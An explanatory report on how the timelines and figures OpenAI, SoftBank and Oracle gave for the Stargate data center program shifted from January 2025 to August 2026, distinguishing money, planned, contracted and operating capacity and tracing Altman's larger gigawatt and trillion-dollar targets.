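# Stated timelines for the Stargate data centers: what the leaders of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle promised, and how the promises changed

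## What did the three leaders promise in January 2025, and by when?

Stargate is OpenAI's name for its program of building data centers, the sites full of chips where it trains and runs its AI models. In January 2025, the name referred only to a new company, which Sam Altman, Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison announced at the White House on January 21. They said it would invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI's use.

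Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Son founded SoftBank, a Japanese group that invests in technology companies, and still ran it in 2025. SoftBank made a large profit on Alibaba and lost heavily on WeWork. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells database software and rents out computing power, and he attended as its chairman and chief technology officer.

OpenAI and SoftBank divided up the work in a joint post, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025). The first equity investors would be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm that the government of Abu Dhabi set up in 2024. SoftBank took "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", with Son as chairman. Oracle, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia would build and run the computing system. Microsoft remained a technology partner, but according to *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*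 (Nolan, 2025), it went from being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider to having a right of first refusal.

Nine days after the announcement, the new company was still looking for a chief executive and a board, according to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025). Later that year, OpenAI executives told Seetharaman and Wang of Reuters that Stargate now covered almost all of OpenAI's work on chips and data centers, including projects that predated the announcement.

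### The wording of the post

OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that Stargate "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years", which means by January 2029. This was a statement of intent, so a shortfall would not make it false. The total also counts money spent on data centers that aren't running yet. Money spent on foundations in December 2028 would count in full, though no chips would run at that site until much later.

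The next sentence is firmer: "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately." But "immediately" applies only to the start of the spending. The partners gave no date by which they would have spent the $100 billion, so strictly speaking the first payment kept the promise. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported a stronger claim, paraphrasing OpenAI as saying that Stargate "had $100 billion to invest immediately", which would mean the money was already in hand. S&P Global understood the figure to include projects already under way, so not all of it was new spending.

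The partners described the buildout in Texas as "currently underway". That was accurate. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a running record that the research group Epoch AI keeps from satellite images, permits and company statements, shows that land clearing at the Abilene site started in May 2024. Everywhere else, the partners were still "evaluating potential sites" while they finalized agreements. On January 31, ten days after the announcement, OpenAI requested proposals for land and power, and separately from firms that could design the sites.

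The post does not include a figure in gigawatts, the number of sites or an opening date for any site. OpenAI later attached the figure of "10 gigawatts" to the January commitment.

### What the men said at the White House

In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) promised more than the companies had. He said Stargate "will invest $500 billion at least" and would create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately".

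Son, who had financial responsibility for the project, was more careful. He said the partners would start deploying $100 billion at once, "with a goal of making $500 billion within next 4 years". He tied those years to Trump's term, which also ends in January 2029. He added that the partners had signed the day before.

Son also said that he had promised Trump $100 billion of investment in December, that Trump had asked for $200 billion, and that he was now back with $500 billion. It was unclear from the start whether the $500 billion included the earlier pledge. Trump told the room that Stargate came on top of it. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) treated Stargate as part of the pledge, and so did Data Center Knowledge's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025), in which Bloomberg's reporters expected Stargate to "draw from that pot."

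Ellison was the only one of the three to describe anything physical. He said ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction in Texas, and "that will expand to 20, and other locations beyond the Abilene location". It is unclear whether the 20 buildings would all be in Abilene or were a first total across several places. He gave no date for finishing the first ten or starting the rest. Bloomberg also found the figure of ten in regulatory filings, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025).

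Altman, whose company would use all of the data centers, gave no dollar figure, size or date for them. He began by saying he didn't have much to add, then called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and spoke of hundreds of thousands of jobs.

| Statement | Who made it | Promise or description | Date attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion invested | OpenAI and SoftBank ("intends"), Son ("a goal"), Trump ("will") | Promise | January 2029 |
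| $100 billion deployed | OpenAI and SoftBank, Son | Promise | Start at once, no end date |
| Ten buildings in Abilene | Ellison | Description of work begun | None for completion |
| Growth to twenty buildings | Ellison | Promise | None |
| Campuses outside Texas | OpenAI and SoftBank, Ellison | Promise, sites not chosen | None |

Only the $500 billion had an end date. Nobody said when a data center would be working.

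### Gigawatts, and four ways to count

Companies usually give the size of a large AI data center as electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. The unit is the gigawatt (GW), which is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). An average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*. That is an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt running all year would supply roughly 830,000 homes.

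A site has two power figures, and people often quote one without saying which. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts the IT power of one Abilene building at 103 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the same building's facility power at about 147 MW, a figure the group chose after comparing six estimates that ranged from 139 to 190 MW. In September 2026, Oracle counted eight buildings on the campus, two fewer than Ellison had. Eight buildings of that size have 824 MW of IT power and nearly 1.2 GW of facility power, so Abilene can correctly be called either a 0.8-gigawatt or a 1.2-gigawatt site.

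Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, about two thirds of it for servers and networking. At that rate, an Abilene building would cost about $3.9 billion, Ellison's ten buildings about $39 billion, and his twenty about $78 billion, which is most of the first $100 billion. Nobody at the White House described any buildings for the other $400 billion.

That gap is a reason to keep apart four quantities that a claim about Stargate can refer to:

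- **Money.** Dollars that someone intends to invest, has committed, or has spent. These are already three different sums, and in January 2025 the $500 billion was of the first sort.
- **Planned capacity.** The power that announced sites are meant to reach when complete. Ellison's ten to twenty buildings would be about 1.5 to 2.9 GW of facility power, if all of them matched the ones in Abilene.
- **Contracted capacity.** The power for which OpenAI has signed agreements, whether or not anyone has built it. OpenAI's word for this is "secured". The post of January 2025 has no figure for it; a later example is the agreement to develop 4.5 GW with Oracle in OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*.
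- **Operating capacity.** The power at buildings where the chips are installed and in use. On the day of the announcement this was zero.

The four move at very different speeds. A company can add gigawatts of planned capacity by issuing a press release and gigawatts of contracted capacity by signing a contract, but the first building at Abilene took about sixteen months to go from land clearing to full operation, according to Epoch AI's dates. A program can easily sign its contracts early and still install its machines late, so a statement that it is "ahead of schedule" means little unless it's clear which of the four the speaker means.

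### Musk's objection

The first public argument about Stargate came partly from this kind of confusion. Within hours of the announcement, Elon Musk replied to OpenAI's post on his platform X, "They don't actually have the money," and then added, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." Musk was advising Trump at the time, but he was not a neutral source, because he owned a competing AI company, xAI, and was suing OpenAI.

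"Wrong, as you surely know," Altman replied to Musk the next day. "Want to come visit the first site already under way?" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*). Musk's claim was about money, but Altman's evidence was a construction site, which shows only that someone has paid for the work so far. The White House gave no figures. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Americans should take the president's and the executives' word for it, and Trump said of Musk, "He hates one of the people in the deal."

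Outsiders knew roughly how much money the three companies had that week. SoftBank had about $25 billion in cash at the end of September 2024, according to Bloomberg's reporters in Data Center Knowledge, who concluded that it could not deliver on Son's pledge from cash alone. But SoftBank could borrow or sell assets, and it owned about 90% of the chip designer Arm, whose market value was around $160 billion. Oracle had about $11 billion in cash and securities, according to Wall Street Journal figures that AFP relayed in Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025). OpenAI was losing money and, by Data Center Dynamics' count, had raised only about $20 billion since its founding, part of it as cloud computing credits.

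Musk's number is harder to judge than his general point. $10 billion was too low if "secured" meant cash, but if he meant money that SoftBank had set aside for Stargate, nobody outside the deal could check it. A person familiar with the project told CNBC that Musk was "far off base" but gave no other figure, according to NBC DFW's *Musk undercuts Trump on Stargate AI investment announcement*.

On the day of his reply to Musk, Altman privately told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would hold 40% of the venture, The Information reported. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the Financial Times reported a lower figure, about $15 billion each initially, and its sources said that the funding was not final and that no government money was involved. Tangermann's *Stargate Gate* quotes one of those sources as saying "they don't have the money committed".

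Reports conflict on how much Oracle and MGX would contribute. AFP, in Fortune, reported about $7 billion each, while Data Center Dynamics reported $7 billion combined. The combined figure seems more likely. If $19 billion buys 40% of the equity and everyone paid the same price per share, all the equity is worth $47.5 billion and the remaining 20% is worth $9.5 billion, which leaves room for $7 billion but not $14 billion. In that case, the four funders would contribute $45 billion and still need $55 billion to reach the "immediate" $100 billion. SoftBank was to raise much of that as debt. For the other $400 billion, Axios reported only that the partners expected a mix of current investors, new investors and lenders.

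Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, thought each man was partly right. They wrote in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* that SoftBank had nowhere near the money for the full project, but that the Texas site was plainly under construction. They regarded only the first phase as certain, and that phase covered just part of the $100 billion.

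SoftBank later described a smaller role for itself than "financial responsibility" might suggest. In its 2025 annual report, SoftBank (2025) told shareholders that it expected each Stargate project to raise its own financing from outside investors, so SoftBank's contribution would be "limited relative to the total project scale". Son therefore expected others to provide a large share of the $500 billion.

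## How did a four-year investment plan come to be called "ahead of schedule"?

On September 23, 2025, OpenAI described Stargate as "ahead of schedule", less than seven weeks after SoftBank's finance chief had admitted that it was running late. Both statements could be true, because SoftBank meant the new company, while OpenAI meant its whole data center program and was counting contracts. Between July 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI also reworded the January promise from a plan to invest money to a plan to sign agreements.

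### Where the 10 gigawatts came from

OpenAI appears to have first given a figure in gigawatts for the plan announced in January in a post on July 22, 2025. It wrote that it had committed at the White House to "invest $500 billion into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure" over four years.

In February, OpenAI had already described plans that could total about 10 GW. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI is combing through over a dozen U.S. states for ideal spots*, quoted Keith Heyde, who directs OpenAI's infrastructure strategy, as planning "somewhere between five to 10" campuses in total. Each would be roughly 1 GW or larger, according to Axios' *Stargate alliance makes short list of states for data center buildout* (2025). At 1 GW each, the total would be between 5 and 10 GW, and larger campuses could take it higher, so Heyde's remarks fit a 10 GW plan but don't state one.

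At about the same time, OpenAI was giving investors a different figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate pivot highlights rift with Microsoft over future AI computing needs* reports that The Information saw documents with a goal of 8 GW in total and with Stargate supplying about 75% of OpenAI's computing power by 2030. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that Stargate was a $500 billion investment but gave no capacity (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). If OpenAI had already settled on 10 GW in January, it seems not to have disclosed that until July.

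### The slow start

OpenAI missed the first interim date it set. In February, its team said it would begin announcing further sites on a rolling basis in the spring, Axios reported. OpenAI announced the first of them in late September.

Oracle's executives, meanwhile, were noncommittal. In March, Ellison told analysts that Oracle was part of Stargate because its cloud ran faster and therefore cost customers less, Gerut (2025) reported. On the next results call, on June 11, an analyst complained that investors knew neither the timing of Stargate nor Oracle's share of it. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, answered that "Stargate is not formed yet", according to AlphaStreet's *Oracle Corporation (ORCL) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). She distinguished Stargate from Oracle's existing business with OpenAI, so she evidently meant the new company, not the construction in Abilene.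 Ellison, who had stood beside the president in January to announce the project, then added that "if Stargate turns out to be everything it's advertised", Oracle had understated how fast its backlog of signed contracts would grow.

The partners had initially promised to deploy $100 billion "immediately". Brown and Jin (2025) reported in The Wall Street Journal on July 21, in *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off*, that the new company had not completed a data center deal in six months. Its near-term goal had shrunk to one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio, according to TipRanks's summary.

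Brown and Jin attributed much of the delay to disagreements between SoftBank and OpenAI, including over where to build. The companies had not settled how many of the data centers would go on sites tied to SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to develop 4.5 more gigawatts of data center* (2025). Meanwhile, OpenAI had gone ahead without SoftBank and signed deals with Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

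The next day, OpenAI announced the Oracle agreement in its July post and said it now expected "to exceed our initial commitment". It also defined Stargate as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its work with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. Under this definition, a contract that did not involve SoftBank counted as progress on Stargate.

SoftBank had not yet adopted that definition. Presenting quarterly results on August 7, its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said Stargate "may be taking a little bit more time than we originally expected", according to the *Q1 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). It was the first time SoftBank had conceded a delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025), and "concrete" negotiations for a first site were still to come, though Goto expected them "soon".

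Analysts pressed Goto for reasons on a second call that day, recorded in SoftBank Group's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025), and he gave a milder version of what the Journal had reported. He said that choosing sites was taking a long time and that the many parties involved had not yet talked some matters through. SoftBank and OpenAI also had separate lists of candidate sites and had to agree on which came first.

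One analyst asked about 96.3 billion yen (about $660 million at the time) in SoftBank's cash flow statement for April to June. Goto said most of it had gone to Stargate and called the amount relatively small, but declined to give the exact figure. Even the full sum is less than 1% of $100 billion, which is a modest start for the partner with "financial responsibility", though it is not a total for the project.

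Goto first said that SoftBank saw deals such as OpenAI's 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle as "distinct from Stargate". Later in the call, Goto said that SoftBank had not yet resolved whether the agreement belonged to Stargate. The newly signed agreement was one of the largest computing contracts ever made, and if it didn't count, Stargate had almost nothing to show by August 2025 beyond a list of possible sites.

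### The Oracle agreement and the five sites

OpenAI and Oracle agreed in July to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity in addition to the Abilene campus. OpenAI published the price, more than $300 billion over five years, in the September post that first used the phrase "ahead of schedule" (OpenAI, 2025). The price averages more than $60 billion a year, about twice the "more than $30 billion" in the Journal's July account.

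Counted from September 2025, the five years of the $300 billion contract end in 2030, more than a year after the four years promised in January run out. Oracle expects revenue from the contract to begin only in 2027, according to a Journal report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI did not say how much of the $300 billion it counts toward the $500 billion.

In the same September post, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five new sites, which they had picked from more than 300 proposals.

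| Site | Builder | Capacity stated in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | Part of "over 5.5 gigawatts" |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | Part of "over 5.5 gigawatts" |
| "Midwest", later Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle, with the developer Vantage | Part of "over 5.5 gigawatts" |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Part of 1.5 GW within 18 months |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, with OpenAI | Part of 1.5 GW within 18 months |

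The 5.5 GW also includes a "potential expansion" of 600 MW near the Abilene campus. According to Epoch AI, SoftBank will own the computing hardware at the Ohio and Milam County sites, and Oracle will own it at the others.

OpenAI said that the five sites, together with Abilene and the CoreWeave projects, brought Stargate to "nearly 7 gigawatts" of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment in the next three years. The capacity figures are inconsistent, because over 5.5 GW and 1.5 GW already total more than 7 GW before counting Abilene and CoreWeave. Adding about 1.2 GW for Abilene would bring the total above 8 GW. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy in its post, and SoftBank published the same numbers in its own version.

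*Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (OpenAI, 2025), published on October 30, added a campus of more than 1 GW in Saline Township. This raised planned capacity to over 8 GW and planned investment to more than $450 billion. But OpenAI described the campus as part of the same 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle. By OpenAI's figures, the new sites under that agreement could now deliver more than 6.5 GW. Planned capacity had apparently risen by a gigawatt with no increase in what Oracle had contracted to supply.

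Planned capacity also included sites for which OpenAI had not yet announced a lease. OpenAI counted Milam County in September but did not announce the lease for that site's 1.2 GW until January 9, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By April 2026, OpenAI had also pulled back from a planned expansion of its Texas campus, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*. The expansion was probably the 600 MW near Abilene.

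### From "invest" to "secure"

OpenAI restated the January 2025 promise at least five times in nine months, and the wording kept shifting.

| Date | How OpenAI put the promise | What the words measure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2025 | "invest $500 billion into 10 gigawatts" | Money | Four years from January 2025 |
| September 23, 2025 | On a path to "securing the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" | Contracts | End of 2025 |
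| October 30, 2025 | "meet the $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" | Unclear | None |
| January 21, 2026 | "expand our U.S. AI infrastructure to 10GW" | Infrastructure, with progress given in planned capacity | 2029 |
| April 29, 2026 | "committed to securing 10GW" | Contracts | 2029 |

In September 2025, OpenAI used "securing" to mean signing contracts, as a step toward meeting the January commitment. It would sign contracts for the whole commitment early and presumably carry them out afterwards. By April 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI was describing securing as the commitment itself. It wrote that in January 2025 "we committed to securing 10GW" by 2029 and that it had now surpassed that milestone. The partners made no such commitment in January 2025. They promised only to invest $500 billion, a figure the April post does not mention.

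The word "secure" is also easy to misread. After the September event in Abilene, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) said the partners had promised "to reach" the 10 GW target by the end of 2025, which a reader could take to mean 10 GW of working data centers within about three months. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* used "lock in", which was closer to what OpenAI meant.

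Heyde described these changes more favorably in an interview with Data Center Dynamics, reposted in BeBeez's *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), saying that the "top-level goals still remain the same" and only the strategy for reaching them was changing. That is a fair description of the capacity target, which stayed at 10 GW from July onward, but it is harder to reconcile with the changes in the verbs used to describe progress toward that target.

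### Did OpenAI secure 10 GW by the end of 2025?

OpenAI had probably not secured the full 10 GW by the end of 2025, though it has not published a figure for that date. In *Stargate Community*, which TMTPost (2026) dates to January 21, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "well beyond halfway" to 10 GW "in planned capacity". Planned capacity is a generous measure because it can include sites without a signed lease, yet even by that measure OpenAI did not claim to have reached 10 GW.

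The April post also suggests that OpenAI did not have 10 GW at the end of January 2026. OpenAI said that it had passed 10 GW and had added more than 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days, which implies a January total of roughly 7 GW. This is an inference from two rounded numbers, but the rounding error would have to be large for OpenAI to have met the target. If it had held 10 GW in January, its April total would have exceeded 13 GW, and it would surely have advertised that.

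Amazon, which had no role in the January 2025 announcement, supplied 2 GW of the 3 GW of late growth, according to The Decoder. Without Amazon, the April total would be about 8 GW. OpenAI had also begun to list a Microsoft campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, among its Stargate campuses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) said Stargate had turned from a three-company venture into a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans. OpenAI did sign more contracts, but some of the growth in the total came from counting more kinds of contract.

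Still, OpenAI's way of counting has considerable merit. Suppliers won't commit billions of dollars to buildings and chips without a customer. Catz told analysts in June 2025 that Oracle doesn't build "unless we've got orders", so a signed contract is the first real sign that a data center is coming. The original four years also haven't run out. When OpenAI published the April post, about 33 months remained until January 2029, roughly twice as long as the first Abilene building took from land clearing to full operation. A large campus takes longer than one building, but contracts signed in early 2026 could plausibly become working data centers by the deadline. It also makes little difference to OpenAI whether the power comes from Oracle or Amazon.

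This supports the claim that Stargate was on course. "Ahead of schedule" is a stronger claim, and it depends on which schedule OpenAI means. In September 2025 OpenAI set a target of securing 10 GW by the end of that year, which it probably missed by up to four months. It was early only relative to the 2029 deadline, which the partners had originally set for investing the money.

### What Son and Ellison said afterwards

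Son's statement in the September 2025 announcement praised SoftBank's data center designs and energy expertise but gave no date. SoftBank Group's version, *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center* (2025), has a passage that OpenAI's lacks, calling Stargate a national buildout "accelerating faster than we even imagined". Goto had conceded the delay the month before. The joint text did give dates for SoftBank's own two sites. Lordstown was to be operational in 2026, and the two sites could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027.

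By the following summer, Son was talking about other projects. On June 24, 2026, he told SoftBank's shareholders that AI was "just the beginning" and that calling it a bubble was an insult, according to DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026). Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* lists plans for a 10 GW data center project in Ohio and a 5 GW project in France but gives no date for Stargate.

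Ellison's June 2025 remark, with its "if," appears to be his last public comment on whether Stargate would arrive as promised. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two new chief executives, spoke for the company at the Abilene event that September. In the joint announcement, he said that Oracle was expanding at "an unrivaled pace" and, like Son, gave no date.

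## What did Altman mean by a gigawatt a week, and what became of the larger targets?

A gigawatt a week was how fast Altman hoped OpenAI would eventually build AI infrastructure. He set no date for reaching that rate and did not make it part of Stargate. He proposed it in *Abundant Intelligence*, a short blog post from September 2025, the month OpenAI first called Stargate "ahead of schedule". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to create a "factory" that could produce "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He evidently meant a whole supply chain, because he said it would need innovation in chips, power, building and robotics. He called the job "extremely difficult" and expected it to take years. He hoped to build "a lot of this" in the United States, whereas the January promise was entirely about American data centers.

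Altman wrote that almost everyone would want more AI working for them, and that a shortage of computing power would force bad choices. Perhaps 10 GW would let AI either work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, he wrote, and "no one wants to make that choice". According to *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025), he said in Texas that month that use of ChatGPT had risen tenfold in 18 months.

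Growth like that is a good reason to build more, but it doesn't show how much more. Altman said a month later that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling about 40-fold a year. Usage can therefore grow very fast without computing power growing at the same rate. He argued that cheaper AI makes people want more of it. That has been true so far, but it doesn't show whether the right pace is a gigawatt a week or a gigawatt a month.

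He left the cost for later. OpenAI would explain its financing "later this year", he wrote, and had "some interesting new ideas".

### The note about 250 gigawatts

That same month, Altman gave his staff a much larger number, 250 GW of computing capacity by 2033. Gardizy (2025), in *Special Report*, a newsletter from The Information, quoted Altman's note to his team, in which he said OpenAI was competing with "better-resourced companies" and "must maintain our lead". Gardizy called the figure "aspirational" and calculated that 250 GW would cost about $12.5 trillion, at $50 billion per gigawatt, and would equal roughly a third of peak American power consumption.

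The note suggests roughly when Altman would have needed the factory. Gardizy reported that OpenAI had contracts for around 8 GW by 2028. To get from 8 GW at the end of 2028 to 250 GW at the end of 2033, OpenAI would have to add about 48 GW a year, or 0.93 GW a week. So unless OpenAI had far more than 8 GW by the end of 2028, the factory would have to run at almost full speed from the start of 2029. Altman did not give this date, which is inferred from two round numbers.

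Electricity was the obvious obstacle. In a newspaper column, Denning (2025) called it infeasible to build enough gas-fired plants in under a decade, because the fastest sustained pace of the past 15 years was 12.5 GW a year. A gigawatt a week is about four times that. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Roytburg that less than a gigawatt of nuclear power could join the grid before 2030.

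OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) offered a partial reply by pointing out that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, more than 8 GW a week. A large country can therefore physically add a gigawatt a week if it sets out to. But China built those plants for its whole economy, and Altman wanted about an eighth of that pace for one company. The Information later judged 250 GW by 2033 unlikely without a quick breakthrough in nuclear fusion or AI servers in space.

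### The $1.4 trillion and its eight years

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, Altman separated what OpenAI had promised from what it hoped to do (OpenAI, 2025). It had promised "a little bit over 30 gigawatts", with a financial obligation of about $1.4 trillion. He called a gigawatt a week an "aspiration", saying "we're not committing to this yet" and that it would be "some time" before OpenAI could afford to start on it.

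The 30 GW goes well beyond Stargate's original 10 GW and includes deals with the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia as well as with Oracle, according to the Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). A chip deal and a building deal can cover the same gigawatt, because the chips need a data center to run in, and Altman gave no breakdown that would rule out double counting. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* listed a $300 billion Oracle partnership and the $500 billion Stargate project as separate parts of the $1.4 trillion, although OpenAI counts the Oracle agreement as part of Stargate.

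In the livestream, Altman said OpenAI would owe the money "over the next many years". Nine days later, on November 6, he said in a post on X, summarized by CIOL (2025), that the period was eight years. That runs to late 2033 and averages $175 billion a year, though nothing suggests the payments are even. OpenAI has not disclosed a schedule for at least one large part of the spending, the $250 billion it promised Microsoft for cloud computing, according to Bao and Zhang of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

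The November post is also the closest Altman came that autumn to the promised explanation of the financing. He expected OpenAI to end 2025 with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year. He hoped to earn more from business customers, consumer devices, robotics and selling computing power to other companies, and said OpenAI might also borrow or sell shares. He wanted no government guarantees for its data centers, and wrote that if OpenAI failed, "the market—not the government—will deal with it". All of this concerned the $1.4 trillion, and he did not explain how OpenAI would pay for the factory.

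### What a gigawatt a week would take

One gigawatt a week is 52 GW a year. Altman hoped to bring the cost down to about $20 billion a gigawatt, or a little over $1 trillion a year. But the $1.4 trillion plan for 30 GW works out at about $47 billion a gigawatt, and at that price 52 GW would cost $2.4 trillion. Altman said that capital costs could eventually halve but did not explain how, according to the Reuters account in Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*.

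Altman attached the $20 billion to "the five-year life cycle of that equipment". If the chips last five years, then after five years at full speed much of the factory's output would go to replacing old machines. The fleet would level off at about 260 GW, close to the 250 GW in the staff note. The match may be a coincidence, but it gives a sense of how large a company Altman had in mind.

OpenAI has added capacity far more slowly than a gigawatt a week. In an April 2026 memo, it told investors that its computing capacity was 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. It therefore added an average of 16 MW a week over those two years, about a sixtieth of the goal, and 25 MW a week in 2025 alone, or a fortieth. The 2025 total may also have been less than OpenAI expected, since Gardizy had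 reported that September that it planned to end the year with about 2.4 GW of Nvidia-powered capacity.

These averages understate how close the goal is if growth continues. *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (Carroll, 2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year. If it kept tripling from 1.9 GW for three more years, OpenAI would reach Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt a week by about the end of 2028. But that pace gets harder to sustain as capacity grows, because tripling from 0.6 GW takes one or two large campuses and tripling from 17 GW takes dozens.

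### The totals of 2026

OpenAI itself has not based its plans on that trend. In 2026 it gave investors a series of totals for 2030, and journalists often compared them with the $1.4 trillion or with each other, although the figures cover different things.

| When | Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 250 GW | Capacity Altman hoped for | By 2033 |
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion, just over 30 GW | Commitments | Eight years, to late 2033 |
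| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Planned spending | By 2030 |
| April 2026 | About 30 GW | Capacity available to OpenAI | By 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Spending on computing power and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |
| August 2026 | About 8 GW of IT power | One leased campus in Ohio | Construction through 2032 |

OpenAI may have cut its spending plans in February, but its old and new totals don't prove it, because they cover different periods. In February it was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). It had earlier talked of spending more than $1.4 trillion "in the coming years", a period that runs about three years longer. If OpenAI spent $600 billion by the end of 2030, it would have $800 billion left for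 2031 to 2033, or about $270 billion a year. That is a steep rise, but spending was always going to be higher in the later years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is well under a third of the larger total's average of $175 billion a year.

In April OpenAI cited 30 GW again, this time with a deadline. It told investors it expected capacity in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027 and about 30 GW by 2030, according to Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*. The October figure was for contracted capacity, whereas the April figure was for capacity OpenAI expected to have available. If both figures cover the same deals, OpenAI had brought the date forward by up to three years.

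The April memo also makes the October commitments look less firm. OpenAI had "identified" just over 8 GW, and Kim's source said it had another 14 GW in view. That left about 8 GW unaccounted for, six months after Altman had described all 30 GW as committed. One likely reason is that a contract for chips doesn't include a site or a power supply.

OpenAI rents much of its capacity and pays over many years, so the $600 billion total, which stops in 2030, leaves out most of the bill for anything that opens in 2029 or 2030. It would therefore also be a mistake to divide that total by the 30 GW. The result is exactly $20 billion a gigawatt, the price Altman hoped for, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had already planned on that price. The Oracle agreement costs about $67 billion a gigawatt over five years.

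By July the spending forecast had risen to about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The figure comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, which the Financial Times reported and Stan (2026) analyzed in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It is 43% higher than the February figure, but Stan warned that the February figure covered "compute" and the July figure "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the rise could be a change of category. The Wall Street Journal reported a different forecast, $750 billion, that same month, and The New York Times repeated it in September, according to Bao and Zhang. OpenAI was therefore probably using more than one definition at once.

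Some of the increase is probably real, because OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 also rose, from over $280 billion in February to $350 billion in July. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over the same five years, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan attributed the improvement to partners who finance much of the construction. Still, $350 billion is only a third of what building a gigawatt a week would cost each year at the price Altman hoped for.

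The April target is even harder to reconcile with a factory that produces a gigawatt a week. Going from 1.9 GW to 30 GW in five years means adding an average of 108 MW a week, about a ninth of Altman's goal. Epoch AI gives 12 GW as an example of what "low double-digit" could mean for the end of 2027. That would leave 18 GW to add over the next three years, which the factory at full speed would produce in 18 weeks. If OpenAI has 30 GW at the end of 2030, it would need to add about 1.4 GW every week to reach 250 GW by the end of 2033. OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn the 250 GW figure, but its own plan for 2030 makes that figure close to unreachable.

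### The Ohio lease

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build on and around the site of a former uranium plant. The campus is probably the 10 GW Ohio project that SoftBank had listed for its shareholders in June. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) also uses the 10 GW figure, which refers to the new energy infrastructure for the site. OpenAI itself announced about 8 GW of IT power.

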